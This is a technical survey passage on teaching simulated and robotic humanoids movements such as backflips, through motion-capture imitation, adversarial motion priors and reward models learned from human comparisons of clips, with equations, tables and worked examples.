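Peng and colleagues removed each device in turn. The table gives the resulting scores as a fraction of the highest possible return.

| Movement | Both devices | No random starts | No early ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
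| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Walking needed neither device. For the other three movements, scores fell sharply without early endings, because a policy could end up falling over and imitating the movement on the ground.

The effect of random starts is easy to miss in these numbers. Without them, the backflip still scored 0.730, but the humanoid made a small backwards hop and stayed upright instead of turning over in the air. The hop probably scored so well because much of the 1.75-second clip is crouching, taking off and straightening up, which a hopping body can match. Peng and colleagues discovered the failure by watching the result. Most of their figures come from a single training run, although they report consistent behaviour across repeated runs.

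With both techniques, the humanoid learned 24 movements from short clips, including cartwheels, rolls, vaults and getting up from the floor. The backflip took 72 million steps to learn, or about four weeks of simulated time. Each skill had its own policy, which often took several days of computing to train.

### Adversarial motion priors

Tracking makes the body follow one recording at a fixed pace. Because the phase advances steadily, a humanoid that stumbles cannot take an extra second to recover before continuing. With many recordings, the method also needs a way to select which one the body should follow at each moment.

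Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, introduced adversarial motion priors to avoid both problems. They stopped comparing the body with a particular pose and trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell recorded movement from simulated movement. It receives two consecutive states, $s$ and $s'$, described by the joint angles, the velocities and the positions of the hands and feet. Training pushes its output $D$ towards 1 if the pair comes from the recordings and towards −1 if the simulated body produced it:

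$$\min_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[(D(s,s')-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}\big[(D(s,s')+1)^2\big]$$

A further penalty stops the output from changing too sharply around the recorded examples, and without it training became unstable. The discriminator's output then becomes a style reward:

$$r^{S} = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]$$

The style reward is 1 for a movement that the discriminator scores as recorded ($D = 1$), 0.75 for one scored midway between recorded and simulated ($D = 0$), and 0 for one scored as simulated ($D = -1$). The total reward is half style reward and half task reward. The policy and the discriminator train in alternation, so as the policy improves, the discriminator must distinguish recorded from simulated movements by subtler differences.

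Nobody has to label the clips or put them in order. The largest collection that Peng and colleagues used had 56 clips of eight people, a little over seven minutes in all. A humanoid rewarded for moving at a given speed walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5, with no instruction about when to change gait. When trained only on recordings of walking, the humanoid scored 0.46 on the task instead of 0.90, because it never learned to run. Another humanoid, trained on separate clips of walking and punching, learned to walk up to a target and punch it.

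The best-known failure of this method is collapse onto a few movements. Given a large and varied collection, the policy tends to imitate a small part of it and ignore the rest, even when some of the ignored movements would suit the task better. In theory the discriminator should prevent this. For the loss above, the ideal output is

$$D^{*} = \frac{p_{\text{rec}} - p_{\text{sim}}}{p_{\text{rec}} + p_{\text{sim}}}$$

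where $p_{\text{rec}}$ and $p_{\text{sim}}$ measure how common a pair of states is in the recorded and simulated data. A policy that keeps repeating one gait makes that gait more common in the simulated data than in the recordings, so $D^{*}$ turns negative and the style reward falls. A real discriminator only approximates this ideal, and the correction is evidently too weak to ensure variety.

A policy can also fail to learn the movement when there is only one clip. The humanoid trained on a front flip learned to shuffle forwards without falling instead. A tracking method can end the episode when the body strays too far from the reference pose, but adversarial motion priors can't do this because they don't match the body to a particular pose. On most single clips, tracking stayed closer to the recording. The average position error for the backflip was 7.6 centimetres with tracking and 15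 with the discriminator, though the discriminator did better on the side flip (12.4 against 19.1).

### Tracking large collections of movement

Since 2025, much of the work on motion tracking has been for physical humanoid robots, especially the Unitree G1. Researchers still train policies in simulation, with rewards close to DeepMimic's, and then run them on the robot.

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, started from videos of people. Software reconstructed the performer's three-dimensional movement from each video, and an optimiser fitted it to the robot's proportions. Their policies often learned to stay on the ground during a jump, because an early attempt that failed on landing earned less reward than not jumping. At first the researchers therefore ended an episode only if the body was more than 1.5 metres from the reference, and they tightened this limit to 0.3 metres during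 training. After trying the policies on the robot, they trained a correction model that made the simulator reproduce the robot's errors, then continued training the policies in the corrected simulator. The robot performed a jump with a half turn in the air and a forward jump of 1.5 metres.

Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, reduced the tuning needed. Their tracking reward has four equally weighted terms, for the position, orientation, velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts, plus three penalties. They used the same settings for every movement. They also refined DeepMimic's random starts by dividing a recording of several minutes into one-second pieces and starting more episodes in the pieces that led to failure, while still starting some in the easy pieces so that the policy didn't forget them. A physical robot performed cartwheels, sprints and jumping spins.

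Newer systems train one policy on a whole library of movements. The amount of data varies enormously:

- *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) describes a policy trained on about 3.5 hours of motion with a single graphics card.
- *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) compares collections of 10,000 to 300,000 clips and reports steady gains in accuracy and stability from more data and larger networks.
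- *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tracker that gets most of its variety from motions reconstructed from ordinary video, which are more diverse than studio recordings but less accurate.

*SONIC-K1* (2026) adapts a general tracker to a small humanoid, and its results show how much the training library matters. The policy succeeded on 97.4% of 1,985 clips not used in training. Under a stricter rule, it succeeded on 93.1%, compared with 63.6% for an earlier version trained on only ten clips.

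Success rates from different systems are hard to compare because each system defines success differently. The rule behind the 97.4% figure allows the hips, hands and feet to be up to 0.25 metres too high or too low. The stricter rule also limits how far the feet may be from their recorded positions. If the robot only has to stay up, the same policy succeeds 98.7% of the time. *Humanoid-GPT* counts a clip as a success if the robot follows it without falling. Success rates also depend on the test clips. *Trust What Repeats* (2026) puts all recordings of a movement, including other actors' versions and mirror images, in either the training set or the test set, because a policy could otherwise get credit for a "new" clip that is nearly identical to one it trained on.

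Flips and other fast movements remain harder for a single policy that has to perform every movement. *OmniXtreme* (2026) reports that policies trained in two common ways, by combining specialist policies into one network or by training on all movements from scratch, became less successful and less accurate as the movements got harder, and that performance fell less with its own method. *Extreme-RGMT* (2026) first trains a general tracker and then adds the highly dynamic skills.

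### Choosing the goal after training

All these trackers need a recording of the movement they are to perform. A behavioural foundation model is trained on many movements in advance, and the user then gives it a goal. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, developed the training method FB-CPR (forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularization) and used it to build Meta Motivo, a model of this kind that controls a simulated humanoid. The user can specify the goal as a reward function, a pose or a recording, and the model needs no further training for each new goal.

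The method relies on the fact that a policy's return depends on two separate things, which states the body will visit and how much reward each state carries. During training, FB-CPR learns about the visits without any task reward. One network, $F$, summarises where the body will go after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and another, $B$, summarises each state as a possible destination. A list of numbers $z$ selects one policy from a continuous family. When a user supplies a reward $r$, the program computes

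$$z = \mathbb{E}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big], \qquad Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$$

where the average runs over stored states and $Q$ is the expected discounted return. The policy for that $z$ has already learned to choose actions with a high $Q$, so a new reward requires only an average. To reach a pose, the program sets $z$ to the value of $B$ for that pose. To imitate a recording, it averages $B$ over the recorded states.

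Most possible behaviours of a humanoid are useless, and a model trained this way could use its capacity to learn them. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore added a discriminator, much as in adversarial motion priors, that rewards policies for visiting states found in the recordings. The discriminator also receives $z$, so each policy has to resemble the recordings that match its own $z$. They trained the model on 8,902 recorded motions, about 29 hours, and 30 million simulated steps. The table compares two sizes of the model with the best specialist methods, which they retrained for every reward, pose or clip.

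| Test | Standard model | Larger model | Retrained specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 rewards | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Success in reaching 50 poses | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Success in tracking 990 test clips | 83% | 84% | 94% |

The model responds within seconds but performs considerably worse than the specialist, although human raters usually found its movements more natural. It has trouble with movements on the ground and sometimes falls or stands unnaturally. It also cannot handle objects or get around obstacles, because it observes only its own body.

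Liao and colleagues pursue similar flexibility by training a diffusion model on the behaviour of their tracking policies. The model generates short sequences of states and actions. At run time, a simple cost function steers the generated movement towards a waypoint or away from an obstacle.

### When the body cannot perform the reference

A recording of one body never exactly fits another. Small mismatches are often harmless, since the policy only has to come close to the recorded movement. Peng and colleagues copied the joint angles of their recorded backflip onto a model of the Atlas robot, which is almost four times as heavy as their humanoid, and trained a new policy that performed the backflip. The policy trained on the humanoid failed completely on Atlas.

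Some references, however, contain movements that no policy can reproduce. Bora wanted a simulated humanoid to stand on one leg and lift the other, and wrote the reference by hand. Every joint angle was within its limits, but with the leg lifted, the body's centre of mass lay 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot, so it would topple if it held the pose.

When the body cannot perform the reference movement, training produces the best compromise that the reward allows. Falling loses a lot of reward, so the policy learns a movement that keeps the body upright and still earns a fair amount for resemblance. In this case, the humanoid kept both feet on the ground. Bora made seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the exploration. Each one shifted the quantity it targeted, but none got the humanoid onto one leg. Changing the reward can only change which of the possible movements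 scores best, and the reference was not one of them.

Bora repaired the reference by tilting the supporting leg sideways, which moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 metres per degree. Covering the whole 0.21 metres would have taken about 22 degrees. Bora tilted the leg by 20 degrees and turned the ankle the opposite way to keep the sole flat, which left the centre of mass 0.02 metres out. When the simulator played back the repaired reference with no learned policy, the raised foot stayed off the ground for the whole movement.

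Repairing the reference was not enough to make the movement easy to learn. A policy that had to discover the tilt through rewards held the joint at 1 to 3 degrees instead of 20. Bora's solution is to feed the reference directly to the joints and have the policy learn only corrections to it. The policy then starts from a movement that already works in playback, though this does not show how well the trained policy will perform.

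Nobody can check thousands of clips by hand, so researchers filter them automatically. Gao and colleagues had an existing physics-based tracker imitate every movement reconstructed from video and kept only those it could reproduce. *Trust What Repeats* uses a library of 142,220 clips, filtered by a program that rejected any in which body parts passed through each other or the ground, the body hung in the air without support, or the pose jumped suddenly. These errors do more damage as a collection grows. *OmniTrack* (2026) reports that, without physically consistent references, success fell from 95.1% with an eighth of a 2.5-hour dataset to 88.2% with all of it.

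### Movements without a recording

When no performer has a body like the simulated one, as with the Hopper, an animator has to create the reference movement. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated dinosaur and a dragon to walk by imitating animations. A hand-drawn backflip is riskier than a walk because gravity alone determines the path of the centre of mass in the air. If the animator draws a flip that lasts half a second and ends at the height it started from, the Hopper has to leave the ground at about 2.5 metres per second and turn at two revolutions per second, which may be more than its joints can produce.

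Even a good reference only approximates what the designer wants, and a policy can score well on resemblance while missing the one part that matters. Bora's training program raised the target for the leg lift whenever the average tracking error was below 0.25 radians. The error stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, so the program raised the target seven times and never held it back. The hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, but this barely affected the error because it was averaged over ten joints and the whole movement.

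Bora recommends using the largest error among the joints that have to move, and checking separately that the lifted foot carries almost no weight. A backflip would need a different check, such as whether the torso has turned all the way round before landing. The designer still has to specify what counts as doing each movement.

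## Learning a reward from comparisons between clips

Researchers trained programs using judgements of the programs' behaviour well before the 2017 backflip experiment, but only on small problems such as balancing a pole.

### Earlier systems that learned from judgements

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had a trainer watch a program and press one key to approve of what it had just done and another to disapprove. Their framework, TAMER, trains a linear model to predict this feedback from the situation and the action, and the program takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

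When actions follow each other quickly, a key press comes too late to match a single action. In Mountain Car, one of the test tasks, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The program chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. They also had nine people train TAMER on Tetris, where it cleared 66 lines on average by the third game. Other programs learned far more slowly, although the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

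A trainer using TAMER has to think ahead, because the program maximises immediate feedback rather than a sum of future rewards. To teach a backflip, the trainer would have to approve of a good crouch before seeing whether it led to a flip. The task must also be quick to learn, because feedback arrives only while somebody is watching. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the framework to situations described by many numbers.

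Other researchers replaced the keys with comparisons. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed an expert two short runs from the same starting state and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. Their method assumed that the expert's answers reflected a target policy and inferred that policy's parameters from them. In the experiments, a program with access to the target policy gave the expert's answers. The method worked on four small control tasks, with policies of 12 to 100 parameters. In Mountain Car, 50 carefully chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones, because random pairs often showed nearly identical behaviour. On two of the other tasks, choosing the questions carefully made little difference.

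Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, asked for a comparison between each new attempt and the best one so far. The program scored each attempt with a weighted sum of the shares of time spent in various typical situations. About 15 rankings were enough for Mountain Car and for a simulated problem of choosing cancer drug doses, again with a program ranking the attempts in place of a person.

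Two years later, in *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) added a model of the user's mistakes and taught simple poses, such as raising a hand, to Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot. In simulated tests, the user made more mistakes when the program underestimated the user's reliability. The underestimate slowed the program's learning, so it kept showing poor attempts that were hard to tell apart.

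These methods relied on simplifications that don't suit a body with many joints. Wilson and colleagues built their policies from a fixed list of features, as Akrour and colleagues did their scoring rules. For a backflip, somebody would first have to work out which features matter, which is much of the difficulty in writing the reward by hand. Wilson and colleagues also needed a simulator that could start from any sensible state, but a complicated body would never reach most random poses on its own. Akrour and colleagues avoided this by showing whole attempts, which take a long time to watch. Christiano and colleagues estimate that using short clips let them collect about 100 times as many comparisons for less than 10 times as much human time.

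### Three processes running at once

The 2017 method trains two kinds of neural network, a policy and a reward model, neither of which has any built-in knowledge of the goal. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy moves the body, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. A selection program cuts pairs of clips from these movements and sends them to a person for comparison.
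3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers collected so far.

The processes run in parallel. The policy keeps training with the latest reward model while the person is still answering, and each new version of the reward model changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximize.

The person watches a video, but the reward model receives only the observation and the action at each time step. For the Hopper, these are 11 observed numbers and three torques, the same inputs available to the hand-written backflip formula. The model scores each time step separately, without using earlier ones. Training finds a combination of the 14 numbers that accounts for the person's choices, so nobody has to pick the terms and their weights, as someone did for the hand-written formula.

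For each pair, the person can choose one clip, call the pair a tie or say that the two clips can't be compared. The program discards the pair in the last case and otherwise stores the answer as two weights, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. These are 1 and 0 if the person preferred clip 1, 0 and 1 if the person preferred clip 2, and 0.5 each for a tie.

### From answers to a reward function

A comparison gives no number that the reward model could learn to reproduce. Christiano and colleagues therefore add up the predicted rewards over each clip and convert the two sums into a probability that the person will prefer clip 1:

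$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$, and $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for deriving scores from paired comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed predicted rewards, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. If the sums are equal, each clip has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 corresponds to about 174 points on the chess rating scale.

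Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the answer that the person actually gave:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \Big( \mu_1 \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu_2 \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

The outer sum runs over all the stored comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time, so they replace each probability $\hat P$ with $0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$ before computing the loss.

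Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second. The formula gives the first clip a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^2) = 0.731$, which the correction reduces to 0.708. If the person prefers the first clip, the loss for this comparison is −ln 0.708 = 0.345. If the person prefers the second, it is −ln 0.292 = 1.231. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.788, and training would reduce it by bringing the sums closer together.

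A training step after the first answer pushes the predicted reward up for the moments in the first clip and down for those in the second. The opposite answer reverses the directions, and the push is about 2.4 times as strong because that answer was less expected. The push is equally strong for every moment in a clip, since the answer doesn't indicate which moment led to the choice. Which moments matter becomes clear only over many comparisons. If clips in which the Hopper lands on its foot are consistently preferred, whatever else happens in them, the moments of landing end up with a high predicted reward.

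The correction allows for random answers because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. It matters most when the model strongly favors one clip. If the model scores one clip 10 higher than the other, the uncorrected formula gives the lower-scoring clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen. If a person then chooses it by pressing the wrong key, the loss is 10, and training would distort the reward model to fit the mistake. With the correction, the lower-scoring clip always has at least a 5% chance, so the loss cannot exceed 3.0 and the mistake barely changes the model.

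Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward, because adding the same amount to the predicted reward at every step changes both clips' sums equally and leaves the predicted preference probabilities unchanged. The zero point would matter if falling ended the episode, because a body with mostly negative rewards would then gain by falling at once. Christiano and colleagues gave all episodes the same length, so the zero point did not affect which policy was best. They shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1.

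Later researchers have kept the formula. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the same probability and loss, and warns that the model may infer preferences poorly if it doesn't capture how a particular judge is irrational.

### Several reward models and the choice of pairs

A single reward model can fit all the answers and still be wrong about movements that nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues train three networks, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. Each sample is as large as the full set, but repeats some comparisons and omits others. The program rescales each network's predictions separately, so that none counts for more just because its numbers are larger, and the policy trains on their average.

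Each network has two layers of 64 units. With the Hopper's 14 inputs, that comes to about 5,200 weights, enough to memorise several hundred answers without learning anything general. To prevent this, the researchers set aside about 37% of the comparisons for each network and measure its loss on them. They adjust a penalty on large weights to keep this loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. A higher ratio would suggest that the network was memorising.

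The program also uses the three networks to choose which pairs to show the person. For every pair the person will see, it draws ten candidate pairs, and each network predicts which clip in each pair the person will prefer. The program then picks the pairs on which these predictions vary most. Suppose the networks predict chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the person will prefer the left clip. The average is 0.5, the same as if all three had predicted 0.5. But in the first case any answer will show that at least one network was badly wrong, whereas in the second the clips may be equally good, and an answer would add little.

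Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would help the training, as Akrour and colleagues tried to do in 2012, but they left that for later work.

### Settings for the simulated robots

The researchers used nearly the same settings for all their simulated robots, including the Hopper that learned the backflip.

| Setting | Value |
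|---|---|
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task) |
| Reward model | 3 networks, each with two layers of 64 units |
| Candidate pairs | 10 for each pair shown |
| Comparisons from the untrained policy | 25% of the total |
| Rate of later comparisons after $T$ frames | proportional to $2{,}000{,}000/(T + 2{,}000{,}000)$ |
| Policy training | TRPO with a discount factor of 0.995 |
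| Bonus for randomness | 0.01 (0.001 for the Swimmer, a swimming robot) |

Anyone who copies the clip length has to choose whether to match the duration or the number of steps, because 1.5 seconds on the current version of the Hopper is about 188 steps, far more than the range given for 2017.

A quarter of the comparisons use clips from an untrained policy, so that the reward model partly reflects the goal when training begins. For a run with 900 comparisons, that is 225 pairs of clips that mostly show a robot flailing and falling. The rate of new comparisons then drops to half its starting value after 2 million frames and to a quarter after 6 million. It never reaches zero, because an improving policy keeps producing movements that the reward model has not been trained on.

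Christiano and colleagues adjusted only one setting of the policy training, the bonus for randomness. TRPO normally explores enough without one, but if the reward model changes after the policy has become nearly deterministic, the policy needs some variety in its actions to find behavior that now gets a higher reward.

They also removed the tasks' penalty for large torques. They dropped the rule that ended an episode when the robot fell, because it would have revealed part of the goal. In the reward used for scoring, they replaced that rule with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of heights and angles. The agent could learn about this penalty only through comparisons.

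### What the judges did

For most of the standard tasks, the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They had one or two sentences of guidance for each robot and a general instruction to choose the clip "in which better things happen", counting only events they saw. They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key to record a tie and the down key for "can't tell".

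The guidance for the Hopper defined the robot's centre as the joint nearest its pointed end. The first priority was for the centre to move to the right, and moving left was worse than staying still. If the two robots were roughly equal, the contractor was to choose the one whose centre was higher. For the Ant, the first priority was to stand upright, or failing that to have the centre as high as possible. If both or neither stood upright, the one moving faster to the right was better.

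These rules roughly restate the environments' reward functions in words. The contractors were therefore mostly applying a given standard rather than their own taste, and their results show how well people can convey a known goal through comparisons. The published guidance doesn't cover the backflip, which the researchers judged themselves.

The formula adds up rewards over a clip, so a judge needs some way to weigh good moments against bad ones. For one task, the guidance was to prefer a robot arm that stays at a middling distance from its target for the whole clip over one that is near for part of it and far away for the rest. The judges also had to allow for clips that began in different situations, because Christiano and colleagues, unlike Wilson and colleagues, did not restart the simulator from a common state. One clip might start with a robot in full stride and the other with a robot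 already on the ground.

An average answer took 3 to 5 seconds, so 700 comparisons took between 35 minutes and an hour. The researchers considered answer time when choosing the clip length. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were seeing. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The best choice was the shortest clip in this range, because shortening it further saved hardly any time. Longer clips were more helpful per answer but less helpful per frame of video.

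### Results on the standard tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks: the Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, a robot arm that reaches for a dot, and two pendulum-balancing tasks. On each task, they compared a policy trained from 700 human comparisons with policies trained from 350, 700 and 1,400 comparisons by a scripted teacher, and with one trained directly on the true reward. The scripted teacher always chose the clip with the higher true reward. They scored all the policies by the true reward.

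With 700 comparisons, the method came close to direct training on all eight tasks. With 1,400 scripted comparisons, it did slightly better on average than direct training, even though the scripted teacher had no information beyond the true reward. The researchers suggest this is because the reward model gives some credit to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier, as it does with reward shaping. However, training on a learned reward was less stable, and its results varied more.

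Human answers were usually slightly less useful than scripted ones. Depending on the task, 700 human comparisons were worth between roughly 350 and 700 scripted ones. But on the Ant task, the policy trained on human answers clearly beat those trained on scripted ones.

The guidance given to the contractors probably explains the result. They put standing upright first, while the scripted teacher followed a reward for forward speed, with only a small bonus for staying upright. An Ant on its back cannot get far, so learning to stand first helps it learn to run. The human judges were therefore working from a better-designed goal, and the result doesn't show that people are more perceptive than a script. A scripted teacher with the same priorities might have done as well.

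There is also less evidence for the results from human answers. Each scripted or direct result averages five training runs, but each human result comes from only one. Since runs with a learned reward vary a good deal, luck could account for some of the differences on individual tasks, perhaps including part of the Ant's lead. Because time was short, one of the researchers, rather than a contractor, judged the clips for HalfCheetah and the reaching arm. The Hopper's progress was uneven because one contractor did not answer on the usual schedule. These problems make precise comparisons between people and scripts unreliable, but they cast little doubt on the general finding that several hundred human answers can replace a reward function on these tasks.

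### The backflip

The standard tasks already had reward formulas, so they didn't need human judges. The backflip was one of a few tests that had no formula. The researchers kept the settings from the earlier experiments and compared pairs of clips themselves, choosing the one that came closer to a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, the Hopper could consistently flip backwards, land upright and repeat the move. According to OpenAI, the judging took less than an hour, during which the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

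The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes of video, about 1% of that experience, and the reward model supplied the reward for the rest.

The comparisons also let the Hopper learn the flip in stages. Even when no clip shows a complete flip, a judge can prefer a Hopper that leans back as it leaves the ground to one that falls on its face, and later prefer half a turn to a quarter. The judge's standard rises as the policy improves, so nobody has to plan the stages in advance. The judge can also mark down a flip that ends in a crash, whereas the hand-written formula had no term for landing.

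This may be why OpenAI found the result more elegant than the flip learned from its hand-written reward, although no blinded raters compared the two. The claim that the Hopper learned to flip is much more certain, because anyone can check it by watching the video.

In a similar test, the researchers used 800 comparisons to teach HalfCheetah to move forwards on one leg, again in under an hour. These runs show that the method can produce movements for which no reward function existed, but they don't show how often it would succeed if somebody else repeated them with different judges.

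### Removing parts of the method

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time and trained again on the simulated robots. They used 700 comparisons answered by a script and averaged the results over five runs. Because the script made no mistakes, these tests show how well the algorithm learns from correct answers, but not how human error affects it.

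On some tasks, asking about random pairs worked better than asking about pairs on which the networks disagreed. Disagreement shows that the networks lack information about a pair, but that information may not be useful. For example, the networks may disagree about a clip of an unusual tumble because nothing like it has come up before, but the answer won't help if the policy never tumbles that way again. On Mountain Car, by contrast, Wilson and colleagues found that chosen questions were far more efficient than random ones. Their random questions were unusually poor, though, because they often showed two nearly identical runs.

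The effect of training a single network is harder to assess. One network can't provide a measure of disagreement, so this version also used random pairs. A difference from the full method could come from either change. Only a comparison with the version that used three networks and random pairs would isolate the effect of averaging. The researchers adopted three networks because they had worked better in early experiments, and they draw no separate conclusion from this test.

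Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked poorly. The reward model is then trained only on the policy's early movements, and once the policy learns different ones, it may optimize a reward that captures only part of the goal.

Comparing single frames instead of clips also did much worse, and getting the same results would have taken considerably more comparisons. An answer about two 60-step clips gives information about 120 moments instead of two. It gives less information about each moment, which is why longer clips were less helpful per frame, but the effort the method requires depends on the number of answers. A person would also struggle with single frames because a still picture doesn't show whether a robot is rising or falling, though this wouldn't have affected the scripted teacher, which read the reward directly.

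The last test replaced comparisons with scores. The scripted teacher reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better, even though an exact score contains more information than a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the rewards, which varies widely within a task. Training a model to reduce its squared error mainly fits it to the clips with extreme totals, because a 10% error on a total of 100 counts 100 times as much as a 10% error on a total of 10. Early in training, though, the policy needs to learn from small differences between mediocre attempts. With comparisons, the model only has to get the order right, and a large difference counts for little more than a moderate one.

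This test left out a further problem, which is that people's scores can be inconsistent. The researchers found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially when judging robots. A judge who gives a clumsy half-turn 7 out of 10 in the first few minutes may give the same movement 3 an hour later, after seeing full flips, but would probably still prefer it to a fall.

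The researchers estimated that there was already little to gain from asking for fewer comparisons. They calculated the costs of another set of experiments, in which the method learned to play Atari video games. A day of computing cost about $25, and the five hours of human judging needed for 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At the same rate, an hour of judging backflips would have cost about $7.

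## Learning harder movements from fewer comparisons

When people teach a backflip with the 2017 method, many of the clips they judge early on show a Hopper flailing and falling. Researchers have since found ways to make early judgements more useful and to collect judgements faster. Some have also taught the Hopper to flip twice in one jump.

### Exploring before anyone judges

PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021, first trains the policy without human judgement, using an intrinsic reward that the program computes itself and that favours unfamiliar situations. By the time a person watches the first clips, the body already moves in many different ways. One clip might show the Hopper leaning back as it pushes off, which gives the judge a basis for choosing between clips.

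One way to measure unfamiliarity is random network distillation, which Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) used in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. One network has fixed random weights and turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network makes large errors in states unlike those it has trained on, so its error can serve as a reward for novelty.

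PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience. It keeps training the policy on stored movements, as soft actor-critic does, and recomputes all their rewards whenever the reward model changes to keep them current. This takes little compute because the reward model's only inputs are the stored observations and actions, so the simulator doesn't have to run again.

Relabelling reduces the amount of simulated experience needed but not the human effort, and it can't correct a mistaken reward model. If the model wrongly gives a high reward to spinning on the ground, relabelling gives every stored example of that movement a high reward until new comparisons correct the model.

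SURF, which Park, Seo and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets more training data from the same number of human judgements. It is semi-supervised, meaning it trains the reward model on both judged and unjudged pairs of clips. If the model is very confident about which clip in an unjudged pair a person would prefer, SURF treats that prediction as a human judgement. It also trains on shorter segments cropped from the judged clips, assuming that the person's preference still holds. Both techniques can add errors, because a confident prediction may be wrong and cropping may remove the moment that decided the original comparison, such as a landing.

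### Judging movements that never took place

Liu and colleagues showed the judge clips that the simulator had never produced. Their method first trains a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A planner then draws many random sequences of actions and uses the dynamics model to predict where each would lead. It keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats. The body carries out only the first action of the final plan before the planner starts again.

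Planning produces poor movements in early rounds and better ones later, so the discarded sequences give the judge a wide range of clips to compare. Liu and colleagues choose pairs by estimating how much information a person's answer would provide about which reward model is right. If three models give chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the person will prefer the left clip, the answer would provide about 0.35 bits. If all three give 0.5, it would provide no information.

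In a simple maze, with 60 comparisons, this method reached the goal in every test after 30 training attempts, while PEBBLE needed 200. Before that, however, this method needed 1,000 recorded attempts to train its dynamics model, while PEBBLE needed only 150 for exploration, so PEBBLE used less experience in total on a single task. The dynamics model doesn't depend on the goal, so reusing it saves experience if several people want to teach the same body different things.

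Liu and colleagues also trained a Hopper to do a backflip, after training the dynamics model on 5,000 recorded attempts. A scripted teacher made the comparisons using the hand-written backflip formula from 2017. The test therefore shows that the planner can produce a flip, but not how many human comparisons it would take. A human judge would also have no way to tell when the dynamics model had predicted a flip that the body can't perform.

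### Movements that depend on what came before

The 2017 reward model scores each moment separately, so it is poorly suited to a double backflip. The Hopper's observation includes the angle of its torso and how fast it is turning, but not how many turns it has made since take-off. A Hopper finishing its first turn in the air can therefore look just like one finishing its second, although only the latter has done the double backflip the judge wants.

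*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by using a transformer as the reward model. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can combine information from many points in a sequence. The reward at each moment depends on everything in the clip up to that moment, so it can reflect how far the body has already turned.

They also dropped the assumption that every moment in a clip counts equally. A judge may decide mainly on the basis of a crash at the end, for instance. The network therefore gives each moment a weight as well as a reward, and the probability that a person prefers clip 1 becomes

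$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^2_t\, \hat r^2_t}$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the reward at moment $t$, computed from the clip so far, and $w_t$ is its weight, computed from the whole clip. The weights in a clip add up to 1. If the reward depended only on the current moment and every weight were 1, this would be the formula from 2017.

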